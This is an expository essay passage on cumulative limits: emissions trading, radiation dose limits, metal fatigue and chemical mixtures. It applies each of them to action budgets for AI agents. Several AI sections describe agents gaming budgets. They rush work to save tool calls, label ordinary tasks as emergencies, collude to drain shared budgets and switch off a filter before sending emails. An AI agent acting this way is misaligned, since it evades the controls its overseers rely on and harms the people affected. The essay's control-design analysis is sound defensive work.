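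Lost data can also be recovered. Suppose an agent may delete 500 files and has deleted 300 by mistake. The operator can restore them from a backup, check that they open, and return most of the 300 to the budget, holding some back for the hours when nobody could use the files. If the operator reset the budget without restoring the files, the agent could delete 500 more on top of the 300 already lost. Confidential data emailed to a stranger cannot be recovered, so a budget for such disclosures should never refill.

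Where it is reasonable for a limit to refill, a rolling count is usually safer than a full reset. A full reset let the driver work 98 hours in eight days, and simulated campaigns against AI action budgets have exploited resets in the same way.

The logging mandate suggests that strictly enforcing an AI action budget could encourage unsafe shortcuts. Suppose an operator limits an agent to 50 tool calls per task and makes the count impossible to falsify. An agent under pressure to finish could save calls by overwriting files without reading them first, or by sending payments without confirming the address. Every task would stay within the limit, but more of them would go wrong. Leaving read-only checks out of the count would remove that particular incentive.

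Other shortcuts are harder to foresee, so the operator also needs to measure the harm that the count is a proxy for. It could introduce the stricter meter in half its departments first, then compare the number of overwritten files and misdirected payments in the two halves. If the meter reduces calls but not mistakes, the operator is counting the wrong thing or the agent is rushing its work.

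## Saving, borrowing and selling unused allowance

A truck driver who is allowed 11 hours of driving a day and stops after 9 cannot save the other 2 for tomorrow or sell them to a colleague. Under cap and trade, power companies can save or sell their unused pollution allowances. The regulator caps total emissions for the year and issues allowances that add up to the cap, usually one per tonne. After the year ends, each company surrenders an allowance for every tonne it emitted. A company with allowances left over can keep them for a later year or sell them to a company that has too few.

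Trading lowers the cost of meeting the same total limit. Suppose two power plants each emit 150 tonnes of a pollutant and each receive 100 allowances, one per tonne. Cutting a tonne costs £100 at plant A and £400 at plant B. If each plant cuts 50 tonnes, A spends £5,000 and B spends £20,000, for a total of £25,000. If A instead cuts 100 tonnes and sells 50 allowances to B, the cuts cost £10,000. At £200 per allowance, both plants are better off. They emit 200 tonnes in total either way, but with trading B emits 150 of them instead of 100.

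### The arithmetic of banking and borrowing

Banking means keeping unused allowances for later years. Let Eₜ be a company's emissions in year t, and Aₜ the allowances it receives for that year, plus any it buys and minus any it sells. Without banking, Eₜ may not exceed Aₜ in any year. With banking, the company has to meet this condition at the end of every year t:

E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₜ ≤ A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₜ

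Borrowing means using future allowances early. A company that can borrow one year ahead may add Aₜ₊₁ to the right-hand side. With unlimited borrowing, the condition has to hold only in the final year.

Suppose a company receives 100, 80 and 60 allowances over three years as the cap tightens. It can install a filter now or put it off.

| Year | New allowances | Emissions, early filter | Balance | Emissions, late filter | Balance |
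|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 110 | −10 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 80 | −10 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Under both plans, the company emits 240 tonnes and has 240 allowances. If it installs the filter early, it can comply by banking alone. Without banking, it would have to sell 30 allowances or lose them after the first year, and would then be short in the next two. If it installs the filter late, it has to borrow allowances or buy 10 in the first year.

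If the company with the late filter goes bankrupt after two years, it will have emitted 190 tonnes against 180 allowances, and nobody will be left to make the promised cut. Borrowing also gives companies a reason to want the government to loosen the cap, whereas those with saved allowances benefit from keeping it tight, because scarcity makes their savings more valuable. Regulators therefore usually allow banking and restrict borrowing. A climate bill that passed the US House of Representatives in 2009, but never became law, would have required companies to repay longer loans with extra allowances as interest. That would have discouraged borrowing without removing the risk of default.

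### The US Acid Rain Program

In 1990 Congress capped power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and forms fine particles that damage the lungs. The cap depends on continuous measurement. The U.S. Code's *Acid Deposition Control* defines the required monitors as equipment that provides a permanent record of emissions and flow. Anyone may open an account and trade allowances, according to a programme description on omb.report, and the EPA must hold an auction every year so that the price is public.

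A plant that emits more than its allowances cover owes a fixed penalty for each excess ton, which was $3,152 in 2006 according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet*. For most of the programme's first decade an allowance cost less than $250, so breaking the rule made no financial sense. Under EPA's *Excess Emissions* (2015), the plant must also make up the excess with allowances, so it cannot simply pay the penalty instead.

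Under the eCFR definition, an allowance covers one ton emitted "during or after" its year, so companies can save allowances but can't borrow them from future years. Companies saved heavily at first. In 1995 the generating units in the first phase emitted 5.3 million tons but had allowances for 8.7 million. By the end of 1999 companies had saved about 11.6 million allowances. A stricter phase covering many more plants began in 2000. The plants emitted 11.2 million tons that year, and companies used saved allowances to cover the roughly 1.2 million tons that exceeded the new allowances.

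Banking therefore brought some of the cuts forward, in exchange for higher emissions later. Emissions from the plants in the programme fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to 5.2 million in 2010, well below the permanent cap of 8.95 million. Cheaper low-sulphur coal and later rules that required further cuts also contributed to this fall.

### The European surplus and its reserve

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005 and mainly limits carbon dioxide. In its first period, companies generally could not keep allowances beyond 2007. Governments had issued too many, and the price fell almost to zero as the expiry date approached. From 2008, companies could save unused allowances for later, so surpluses accumulated instead of expiring.

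The financial crisis then cut industrial output, while the supply of allowances stayed on its planned path. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) puts the number banked by the end of 2012 at 1.75 billion. That is more than the system's average annual emissions from 2013 to 2025. After the price had reached record lows, an early response was a plan to delay the auction of 900 million allowances, as BusinessGreen reported in *European Parliament backs plans to push up carbon price*. Budín's *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn* (2026) notes that the price was still well below €10 a tonne in 2015.

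Companies stayed within the cap even when the price was low, and the low price may only have meant that the cap was easier to meet than expected. But a power station built while allowances are cheap can run for 40 years, and the EU wanted a price that would influence such investments.

Its remedy was the Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019. Each year the Commission counts the allowances in circulation, roughly those issued since 2008 minus those used, and uses a fixed rule to adjust the number auctioned over the next 12 months.

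| Allowances in circulation | Adjustment to auctions |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withhold 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withhold the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Release 100 million from the reserve |

About 1,023.5 million allowances were in circulation at the end of 2025. The Commission will therefore withhold the excess over 833 million, which is 190.5 million allowances, between September 2026 and August 2027. Companies keep all the allowances they have saved, but fewer new ones will be for sale.

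Withholding allowances would by itself only postpone emissions, but since 2023 any allowances in the reserve above 400 million have become permanently invalid. The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits* puts the total cancelled by the end of 2024 at 3.2 billion, each of which could have permitted a tonne of emissions.

In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop these cancellations and keep the allowances as a buffer (*EU reinforces stability and predictability of its carbon market*, 2026). Governments and the European Parliament agreed in October to keep the cancellations but raise the threshold to 700 million. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. According to Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*, the Council, which represents the governments,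 still had to adopt it.

The Czech MEP Ondřej Knotek, whose party backed the change to the ETS, calls it small and cosmetic in Respekt's *Europoslanci schválili úpravu systému povolenek ETS*. He is probably right about the near future, because the extra 300 million allowances stay in the reserve unless the number in circulation falls below 400 million or the price rises very sharply. The Commission's wider review, published in July, could matter more. Sandbag's *EU ETS review* (2026) lists raising the cap itself among the proposals with a significant effect on supply.

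The EU allows a little borrowing. A factory normally receives its free allowances for the current year by 30 June and has until 30 September to cover last year's emissions, so it can cover them with the new allowances. It cannot use allowances from later years, because they have not been issued yet. Restricting borrowing removes only one source of pressure to relax the cap, and pressure has still built up, mostly over energy prices and foreign competition.

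### When trading moves the harm

Trading is safest when the harm depends only on the total. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, but a ton of sulphur dioxide does more damage upwind of a city than upwind of an empty plain. A sulphur dioxide trade can therefore increase the harm without changing the total, for example by creating a hot spot, a place where emissions concentrate.

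The Acid Rain Program produced fewer of these than critics had feared. Some of the largest cuts came at big, dirty plants in the Midwest, where removing a ton was relatively cheap. But in 2018 the economists Ron Chan, Maureen Cropper and colleagues compared actual emissions in 2002 with what they would have been if each plant had stayed within its own allocation and savings. They estimated that trading had raised health damage by more than $2 billion that year, because emissions had moved to plants where each ton did more harm. The allowances didn't account for that difference. The programme as a whole still prevented far more damage than trading added.

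In 2008 a US federal appeals court ruled against a successor programme, partly because trading across a whole region could not guarantee that each state stopped polluting its downwind neighbours. The EPA's replacement limited trading between states and did not accept the old allowances. Their price fell from over $1,500 in late 2005 to less than $1 in 2012, so the allowances that companies had saved became almost worthless. Saving works only if companies trust the regulator to keep accepting the allowances they hold.

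Evidence from California is mixed. Meredith Fowlie, Stephen Holland and Erin Mansur studied a market in nitrogen oxides around Los Angeles. Emissions from plants in the market fell about 20% relative to similar plants under conventional rules, and the change did not differ significantly with the income or ethnicity of the neighbourhood. Lara Cushing and colleagues later studied the state's carbon market, where the local harm comes from other pollutants released by the same chimneys. In the market's first years, 52% of regulated sites increased their average greenhouse gas emissions within the state, and the neighbourhoods near those sites were poorer and had more residents of colour.

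Danae Hernandez-Cortes and Kyle Meng reached the opposite conclusion about the carbon market, finding that the pollution gap between disadvantaged communities and others had been widening but began to narrow once trading started. Their method is better suited to isolating the market's effect because they compared regulated plants with unregulated ones. Cushing and colleagues compared periods before and after trading began, when the economy was also recovering. Still, the average gap can narrow while emissions rise at some refineries, which doesn't help the people who live beside them.

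A regulator can reduce this risk by combining a tradable total with local limits that nobody can trade. American power plants must meet local air-quality rules no matter how many sulphur allowances they own.

Radiation dose limits address an entirely local harm, because each limit protects an individual worker. Before 1991 American workers could bank unused allowance as they got older, but they could never sell it. Suppose a worker who expects to receive 10 mSv this year could sell 30 mSv of her 50 mSv limit to a colleague. On the linear model, the expected number of cancers would depend only on their combined dose. But the colleague could now legally receive 80 mSv, and his employer could buy its way around a limit that exists to protect him. The workers most willing to take extra dose for money would probably be those who needed the money most.

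### Carrying over an agent's budget

Suppose a team's agents may take 100 risky actions a month and normally need 60. If the unused 40 expire at the end of the month, the team has a reason to use them even if the actions aren't worth the risk. The agents could take those 40 on the last day and the next month's 100 the day after, for a total of 140 in two days. Unlimited carry-over removes this incentive but allows a larger burst later. After saving 40 actions a month for a year, the team could take 580 in a single month.

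Those 580 actions are still within the cap if it represents a total risk the principal accepts, but not if it reflects how many actions people can review in a month, because reviewers can't save spare time from March for the following January. A reasonable compromise is to let the team bank up to 50 actions, which makes the most it can take in any month 150, and to keep the short-term limits in force.

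An operator could also make savings depend on a good record. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a reserve that an agent can use only after a minimum number of review cycles. The reserve holds computing tokens rather than a risk allowance, but the same delay would give people time to find mistakes before saved allowance became usable. Whatever its balance, the agent also needs approval for each payment, signature, deletion or message to a third party.

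Borrowing is harder to justify for agents than for power stations. An operator can delete an agent as soon as it has used next month's budget, and a team that starts a month 80 actions short will probably ask for a larger allowance. If an action turns out to have used more of the budget than was deducted for it, the operator can take the difference from the next budget, as the EPA does with excess tons of emissions. The principal should pay any fine.

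### Pooling and trading between agents

Pooling suits agents that do similar work for the same principal, because busy agents can use allowance that less busy ones don't need. But if agents have to reserve allowance before they act, pooling also encourages hoarding, because each agent has a reason to reserve early and hold more than it needs in case the others empty the pool. Unused reservations should therefore expire.

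In simulations by Mohammadi, a rogue group of agents used so much of a shared budget that an innocent group completed only 48% of its work. Separate ledgers, with a sub-budget set at 60% of the total, raised that share to 89%, and the overall limit still held. When 40 colluding agents split a large transfer into small pieces, capping each principal at 5% of the budget cut the amount they moved from $459,000 to $200,000. Mohammadi also proposed tokens of risk allowance that one agent could pass to another, but did not test them.

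The union bound does not require equal shares, which is a good mathematical reason to allow transfers. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a route planner that keeps an aircraft's total chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone below a set level. The planner can accept more risk where a shortcut saves a lot of time and less where it saves little. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams) extends this to several agents by raising or lowering a price for risk until the agents' total demand matches the limit.

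Researchers have also studied how people could trade risk. *Coherent measurement of factor risks* proves that, in a model of a bank, trading desks that can buy and sell their risk limits reach the best overall result however the limits are first allocated. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2008) propose a market in risk for employees who need access to sensitive information, and argue that with the right incentives the employees' choices will also be best for the organisation.

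These results depend on correct risk estimates, and trading can greatly increase the harm from a wrong one. Suppose five agents share a 1% risk budget equally, and one of them carries ten times the risk recorded in the ledger. Without trading, the true total is at most 4 × 0.2% + 10 × 0.2% = 2.8%. With trading, the underestimated agent can outbid the others because it gets more work done per unit of budget than it should. If it buys the whole budget, the true risk can reach 10%. A limit on how much of the budget any one agent may hold would reduce this maximum.

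Transfers also need to stay within one kind of harm, and each person at risk should have their own limit. Suppose a landlord's agents may send 100 rent demands a week between them. Which agent sends each demand matters much less than whether 40 go to the same tenant, so the agents can trade the 100 among themselves, provided each tenant has a separate limit that no agent can sell.

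## Who may exceed the limit: patients, emergencies and planned exceptions

No rule limits the radiation dose a nuclear worker may receive as a hospital patient, although she may not buy a colleague's unused dose allowance for her work. According to Mass General, a hospital in Boston, an average CT scan gives between 1 and 15 mSv. Her doctor could order more scans even if ten in one year had already given her more than her annual limit at work.

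### Why patients have no dose limit

ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) argues that dose limits for patients would often do more harm than good. The patient who bears the risk of a scan also receives its benefit. Doctors must instead justify each examination as likely to do the patient more good than harm, and then use no more radiation than the image requires. Japan's Ministry of the Environment likewise warns that a limit could keep patients from tests or treatment they need.

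Another argument is that a patient's past dose should make no difference to the next decision. Suppose Anna has never had a scan and Ben has had ten, at 10 mSv each. Both arrive at a hospital with chest pain. For each of them, a 10 mSv scan has a 1 in 50 chance of finding a treatable condition that would otherwise be fatal.

1. At 5% per sievert, the scan adds 0.01 × 5% = 0.05% to each patient's risk of fatal cancer, or 1 in 2,000.
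2. Ben's added risk from all his scans would be 0.55%, compared with 0.05% for Anna. But 0.5 percentage points of Ben's risk come from earlier scans, and refusing this one would not remove them.
3. A cap of 100 mSv would stop Ben's scan. It would spare him a 1 in 2,000 risk and leave him with a 1 in 50 risk.

This assumes that risk rises in a straight line with dose. If each further dose did more damage than the last, Ben's scan would be more dangerous than Anna's.

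The same calculation applies to a worker who has reached 50 mSv. Her dose is capped because her employer controls it and profits from the work, and could otherwise keep adding to her risk. A doctor, by contrast, is supposed to decide in the patient's interest. If each scan is worth its risk to the patient, then all of them together are too, and a cap could only block useful scans. People who want to track patients' doses doubt that every scan is worth its risk.

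### The dispute over tracking patients' doses

Madan Rehani, a radiation protection researcher at Mass General, once asked about half a dozen radiologists to guess the highest dose a patient might receive over a couple of years. Most said around 20 mSv, or 50 at most. Rehani, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Patients undergoing recurrent CT scans*, then searched dose records covering 324 hospitals for patients whose CT scans had added up to 100 mSv or more within one to five years. According to Jreije (2026), they found roughly 33,000, or 1.33% of about 2.5 million patients.

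Estimates of how many patients reach 100 mSv vary. Vassileva and Holmberg conservatively estimate 0.9 million worldwide, about one in five of them under 50. AuntMinnie's *High CT radiation doses affect patients worldwide* reports an estimate by Rehani and Michael Hauptmann of more than 2 million in 35 countries over five years. Brower and Rehani (2021), in *Radiation risk issues in recurrent imaging*, estimate that 3 in 10,000 CT patients could receive more than 100 mSv in a single day.

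Many of these patients are seriously ill. In a Dutch study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch group reignites debate over CT dose*, 80% of those with high doses had their first scan because of cancer. An added 0.5% risk of another cancer decades later matters little to an 80-year-old with a tumour, but more to a 25-year-old with kidney stones or Crohn's disease, a bowel inflammation, who may need scans for years. The Dutch researchers think knowing a patient's total dose could make doctors more careful, especially with younger patients.

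The strongest argument for tracking is that a high total can reveal earlier mistakes. Ben's record may show that two hospitals scanned him for the same complaint, or that ultrasound would have been enough, even though his ten earlier scans don't make the eleventh more dangerous. A doctor who looks at one request at a time could miss this. Doctors can also plan ahead. If the 25-year-old is likely to need 20 scans of 10 mSv each, switching her to a method that halves the dose would reduce her expected total by 100 mSv.

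The IAEA has encouraged hospitals to track patients' exposure to help justify scans and reduce doses, not to cap their exposure. In 2019 it brought together experts from 26 countries to discuss repeated scans, and Brambilla, Vassileva and colleagues published a call for action in *Multinational data on cumulative radiation exposure of patients from recurrent radiological procedures* (2020). A joint position statement supported by nine organisations followed.

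American professional societies objected. In a joint statement in August 2021, the medical physicists' association, AAPM (2021), the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Health Physics Society advised doctors not to use the dose from a patient's earlier scans when making medical decisions. The British Institute of Radiology (BIR) explains that doctors should still consider what those scans showed. David Larson, who chaired the ACR's quality and safety commission, called previous care "water under the bridge" in a news release from ACR (2021). The ACR also feared that regulators or insurers would set arbitrary limits and deny care, according to its *Speaking Up*.

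The societies' statement does not apply when doctors are assessing direct injury to a particular organ, such as the skin or the lens of the eye. Earlier doses to that organ matter in these cases because they may have brought the patient close to the threshold for injury.

The societies are right about Ben's chest pain. Their argument is weaker against a hospital that reviews its high-dose patients afterwards, because the review delays nobody's scan and may uncover poor practice. The concern about insurers is reasonable, but it is a reason to restrict who may use the totals rather than to stop collecting them.

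In 2025 Rebecca Smith-Bindman and colleagues estimated that the 93 million CT scans Americans had in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or one for every 900 scans. The ACR replied that this figure came from a statistical model, not from patients' outcomes. That is true, but regulators use the same kind of extrapolation to set workers' dose limits. The estimate does little to support tracking individuals, though, because about 62 million people had those scans, and most of the projected cancers would probably occur in people who had only one or two and never came near 100 mSv. Fewer unnecessary scans and lower doses per scan would help these people much more than tracking their cumulative doses.

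### Emergencies and planned special exposures

A worker who enters a damaged reactor building to rescue a colleague takes a risk for someone else's benefit, so the argument for exempting patients does not cover her. But if the 50 mSv limit allowed no exceptions, the colleague could die. EPA guidance for American emergency workers therefore allows 100 mSv to protect critical infrastructure and 250 mSv to save lives or protect large populations. Only volunteers who fully understand the risk may go above 250 mSv. Japan raised its emergency limit from 100 to 250 mSv days after the 2011 tsunami, and six workers at Fukushima still exceeded it. Agreeing on such levels beforehand spares people from having to consent to a new limit during a crisis.

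eCFR's *Planned special exposures* also lets American employers plan for a worker to exceed the limit, but only in exceptional situations where the alternatives are unavailable or impractical. The employer must authorise the dose in writing, check the worker's lifetime dose history, explain the purpose and risks to her beforehand, and tell her in writing within 30 days how much she received. eCFR's *Records of planned special exposures* requires the employer to record why the work was necessary and which manager approved it.

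The extra dose counts toward separate limits of 50 mSv in a year and 250 mSv in a lifetime, and does not reduce the worker's ordinary allowance in later years. If she exceeds her ordinary limit in an accident or emergency, the excess also counts toward these separate limits, leaving her less room for planned exceptions.

Employers must inform the worker, but the NRC does not require her written consent. The NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* describes the duty to inform as a brief refresher of her earlier training that need not give a precise probability of harm. By contrast, the rule for Department of Energy sites in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires each worker's written consent.

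The NRC has received no report of a planned special exposure since it created the procedure in 1991. It suspects that the paperwork deters employers, especially the search for a worker's lifetime dose history. It also notes that workers' doses rarely approach even a small fraction of the limits, and that employers with a high-dose job can add shielding or share the work among more people.

### The proposed extension of the annual limit

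The NRC's 2026 proposal would add an easier procedure, the planned occupational dose limit extension. The agency treats the annual limit as one year's share of an acceptable lifetime dose, so in its view a worker who received less than the limit in earlier years can safely use some of the difference later. The extension would bring back a form of dose banking, which American rules dropped in 1991.

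| | Planned special exposure | Proposed extension |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional situation required | Yes | No |
| Dose history the employer must check | Lifetime | Current year and the previous four |
| Most in one year, including ordinary dose | 100 mSv | 100 mSv |
| Longer-term limit | 250 mSv of extra dose in a lifetime | 250 mSv of total dose over five years |

The employer would still have to authorise the extension in writing and inform the worker. Minors and workers who have declared a pregnancy could not take part, and the separate limit for the lens of the eye would still apply.

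Suppose a worker received 60 mSv in total over the previous four years. The five-year limit would allow her another 190 mSv this year, but the one-year limit allows only 100 mSv.

The five-year limit has a gap, however. The employer checks it only when authorising an extension, and doses from extensions would not reduce the worker's ordinary limit afterwards. On a literal reading, a worker with no previous dose could receive 100 mSv in each of her first two years and the ordinary 50 mSv in each of the next three. Her five-year total would be 350 mSv, although the five-year limit for extensions is 250 mSv. The NRC could close this gap by applying the five-year limit to ordinary doses as well.

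NRC staff expect employers to use extensions sparingly, for work such as refuelling and upgrades, according to ASNT's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*. But the proposed text does not require this, and an employer could find an extension cheaper than shielding or extra staff.

Consent is also less certain for a paid worker than for a relative at a hospital bedside. Under the same proposal, someone caring for a patient who must stay in hospital after radioactive treatment could accept up to 20 mSv per course, compared with the usual public limit of 1 mSv a year. The NRC justifies this partly on the grounds that caregivers are usually family or close friends, are unpaid and knowingly accept the dose. A worker on an extension is paid and may worry about her job if she refuses. Martinez told Nuclear News that rewarding workers for higher doses would make it harder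 to tell whether their consent was informed and voluntary.

Employers cannot use the extension until the NRC issues its final rule. The agency refused requests for a longer comment period and closed comments on 31 August 2026.

### When an AI agent may exceed its budget

An action budget can cause harm if it runs out and blocks an action that someone needs. Suppose a company lets an agent disconnect up to 20 computers a month from its network, because each disconnection interrupts somebody's work. By the 25th, the agent has used all 20 disconnections when it finds malicious software spreading from another computer. Disconnecting that computer would cost about £200 in lost work, while waiting until morning could cost £50,000.

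A budget can also run out halfway through a task. If an agent cancels a customer's old insurance policy and then has no budget left to buy the new one, the customer is left uninsured. The agent should reserve enough budget for both steps before it starts.

The twenty-first disconnection is no riskier than the first, just as Ben's next scan is no riskier than Anna's. But an agent could say the same about every action after the limit, and a budget that always gave way would limit nothing. Past dose can be irrelevant for patients because a doctor weighs each scan on the patient's behalf. Nobody does that for each of an agent's thousands of actions, so a person needs to do it for the exceptions. The radiation rules suggest four questions to ask:

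1. **Who gains?** The case is stronger if the action prevents serious harm than if it merely helps the operator finish a job.
2. **Who bears the risk?** If it falls on the person who gains, the exception resembles a medical scan. If it falls on outsiders, it resembles an employer adding to a worker's dose.
3. **Who consents?** The people at risk should agree where possible, knowing what could go wrong and free to refuse. The operator cannot consent for them.
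4. **Does the excess go on the record?** The entry should include the reason, the expected and actual harm, and the name of the person who approved it.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to delete her own old photographs after its deletion budget has run out. Her request passes the first three easily, provided the agent has confirmed who she is and the photographs are hers alone. A sales team's request to send 500 emails beyond its cap fails, because the team would benefit while the customers whose data might leak would bear a risk they have not agreed to.

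Dealing with the infected computer is more like a rescue, where there may be no time to ask everyone affected. The company could authorize the agent in advance to disconnect up to five more computers in an emergency, alerting a manager each time. This reserve should be small and limited to actions that are easy to reverse, because an agent under pressure to finish may describe ordinary work as urgent, and an attacker may try to convince it that there is an emergency. The agent can request exceptions beyond the reserve but should not be able to grant them itself.

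The company should also watch how often the agent uses the reserve. If it does so every month, either the ordinary budget is too small or the agent is calling too many things emergencies.

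## When harms do not add up

Ben's eleventh scan adds the same cancer risk as his first only if risk rises in a straight line with radiation dose. An operator can add up any charges, but the total reflects the harm only if each charge is accurate regardless of what happened before and what else is happening at the same time.

A total dose d does harm f(d). If a ledger records the harm from two doses a and b separately, its total is f(a) + f(b), but together the doses do f(a + b). In practice, these are equal for every a and b only if f is a straight line through zero. For example, if f(d) = d + d², the ledger records 2 + 6 = 8 units of harm for doses of 1 and 2, but a total dose of 3 does 12.

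### The linear no-threshold model

Radiation protection assumes that harm is proportional to dose, even at the lowest doses. This is the linear no-threshold model. *The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* describes critics on both sides. Some think the model understates the risk of low doses, because irradiated cells may also affect neighbours that the radiation missed. Others think cells adapt to low doses, so these doses do no harm or even some good. Defenders of the model argue that any safe threshold could be no higher than a few tens of milligrays.

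Some of the best direct evidence comes from INWORKS, the International Nuclear Workers Study. The atomic bomb survivors received their doses almost at once, but nuclear workers receive theirs a little at a time, which is the kind of exposure a cumulative limit is meant for. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports on 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States, who were followed for an average of about 35 years. All had worn radiation badges and worked in the industry for at least a year, and 28,089 of them died of solid cancers, which exclude leukaemia. The researchers compared workers of similar age, sex, country and social position who had received different total doses. They left out each worker's most recent ten years of dose, because a tumour takes time to develop.

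The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray. For a worker with the average total dose of 17.7 mGy, the rate would be about 0.9% higher than without the exposure. That increase is very hard to detect when about a fifth of people die of such cancers anyway. The researchers also repeated the calculation using only lower doses.

| Range of total dose | Increase in death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
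|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| Up to 200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| Up to 100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| Up to 50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| Up to 20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

If doses below 50 mGy did no harm, the estimate for that range should be near zero, but it is not. The last row is inconclusive, because it is compatible with a death rate at 20 mGy anywhere from 3% below normal to 8% above.

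Smoking does not seem to explain the result. Excluding lung cancer lowers the estimate only to 46%, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking often causes, showed little association with dose. The early dose records are a bigger concern. The estimate is 122% for people hired in 1958 or later but only 20% for those hired earlier, when dose badges were less accurate, so the overall estimate combines two very different results. In *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018) found a lower increase of 28% per sievert for all cancers except leukaemia among 167,003 British workers, many of whom are also in INWORKS.

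A lifetime total also assumes that a dose counts the same whenever the worker received it. Daniels, Bertke and colleagues (2024) tested this on the INWORKS data in *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality*. The estimated increase in cancer mortality was 69% per gray for doses received 10 to 30 years earlier, 52% for those received 30 to 40 years earlier, and zero for doses received earlier than that. Doses received before the age of 35 also appeared to add almost nothing to the risk. Neither pattern was statistically significant, and the intervals are too wide to confirm that all doses count equally or to justify leaving old ones out of the total.

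*Population Studies and Molecular Mechanisms of Human Radioadaptive Capabilities* argues that very few studies show direct harm from low doses. Many studies treat an increase in DNA breaks as a sign of danger, although cells may also break their DNA as a normal part of controlling their genes. This is a fair objection to studies that count DNA breaks, but it doesn't apply to INWORKS, which measured deaths.

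### The NRC's decision to keep the model

The executive order behind the NRC's 2026 proposal claimed that the linear model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" (Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*). The NRC keeps the model while conceding that cells repair DNA and probably adapt to low doses, and that the margin of error at very low doses includes no effect. But its staff argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if repair were completely effective at low doses or a single track of radiation could do no damage, and they thought this unlikely.

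The agency also wants to put less emphasis on the "no-threshold" part of the model. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) describes this as narrowing the model's applicability. The position is awkward because a straight line through zero has no threshold by definition. It makes more sense as a restatement of the agency's complaint about the cost of ALARA.

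Where regulators think risk is not proportional to dose, they can adjust the weight they give each dose. ICRP assumes that radiation received slowly or in small doses carries half the risk per sievert that high, sudden doses would suggest. The NRC accepts that the size of this reduction is a matter of judgement, and Richardson and colleagues found no evidence for it in nuclear workers.

An AI operator can make a similar correction with Chen's method, which deducts from the budget the change each action makes to the running total. One rent reminder does a tenant little harm but the fiftieth is harassment, so each reminder should use more of the budget than the last. But the operator has to know how harm grows with repetition, and an attacker will look for actions whose harm the operator has underestimated.

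### Miner's rule and the order of loads

Miner's rule is the sum of life fractions that engineers use for an engine disk with two thrust ratings. It predicts that a part will fail when

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = 1

where n is the number of cycles at one load and N the number that would break the part at that load alone. Milton Miner, an engineer at Douglas Aircraft, published the rule in 1945. In his own tests on aluminium, parts failed at sums between about 0.6 and 1.5, and engineering textbooks often give a range of 0.7 to 2.2.

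Part of this spread is ordinary variation between samples, but the order of the loads also matters. The fatigue researchers S. S. Manson and Gary Halford proposed a formula for how much life remains at a second load after some cycles at a first:

n₂/N₂ = 1 − (n₁/N₁)^((N₁/N₂)^0.4)

Suppose a part breaks after 1,000 cycles under a heavy load and after 100,000 under a light one. It runs at one load for half the cycles that would break it, then at the other until it fails.

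| Order | Fraction of life used at the first load | Fraction left at the second | Sum at failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, then light | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Light, then heavy | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |

When the heavy load comes first, it starts a crack early, and the light load can then extend it. The light load alone would have taken a very long time to start a crack, so when it comes first, it does little before the heavy load begins. The effect can reverse in a part that already has a notch or crack, because one heavy pull can leave the metal around the tip squeezed together, which slows the crack's growth under later, lighter loads.

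The usual remedy is a safety factor. For welded joints under varying loads, the International Institute of Welding recommends limiting the sum to 0.5 instead of 1, or to 0.2 if the average load also fluctuates.

A factor of this kind suits a disk because nobody arranges its flights to break it as soon as possible. In the example above, someone trying to do so would use only 0.11 of the part's life at the heavy load before switching to the light one. The formula then leaves 0.29 at the light load, so the part fails at a sum of 0.40, below even the limit of 0.5.

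Order matters for AI agents too. If an agent sends 100 emails and then switches off the filter that blocks confidential attachments, it has exposed nothing in those emails. If it switches off the filter first, all 100 could leak something, but the ledger shows the same 101 actions. A safety factor large enough for the worst order would make the budget useless for ordinary work. Instead, the operator could count each email as, say, ten from the moment the filter goes off until someone has checked that it is on again. This covers only the dangerous sequences that the operator has thought of, so changes to safeguards should need separate approval no matter how much of the budget is left.

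### Mixtures and synergy

Workers often breathe several chemicals at once. OSHA's formula for mixtures divides each concentration C by its limit L and adds the results:

C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … ≤ 1

A worker who breathes two solvents, each at 60% of its limit, is within both limits, but the fractions add up to 1.2, which exceeds the combined limit of 1. ACGIH recommends adding fractions this way for chemicals with similar effects on the same organ. If one chemical damages the liver and another irritates the eyes, the sum is a poor measure of either harm.

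The sum is too low when one exposure makes another more dangerous, an effect called synergy. In 1979 Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman compared annual lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men among insulation workers, who had handled asbestos, and among other men.

| | No asbestos work | Asbestos work |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 11.3 | 58.4 |
| Smokers | 122.6 | 601.6 |

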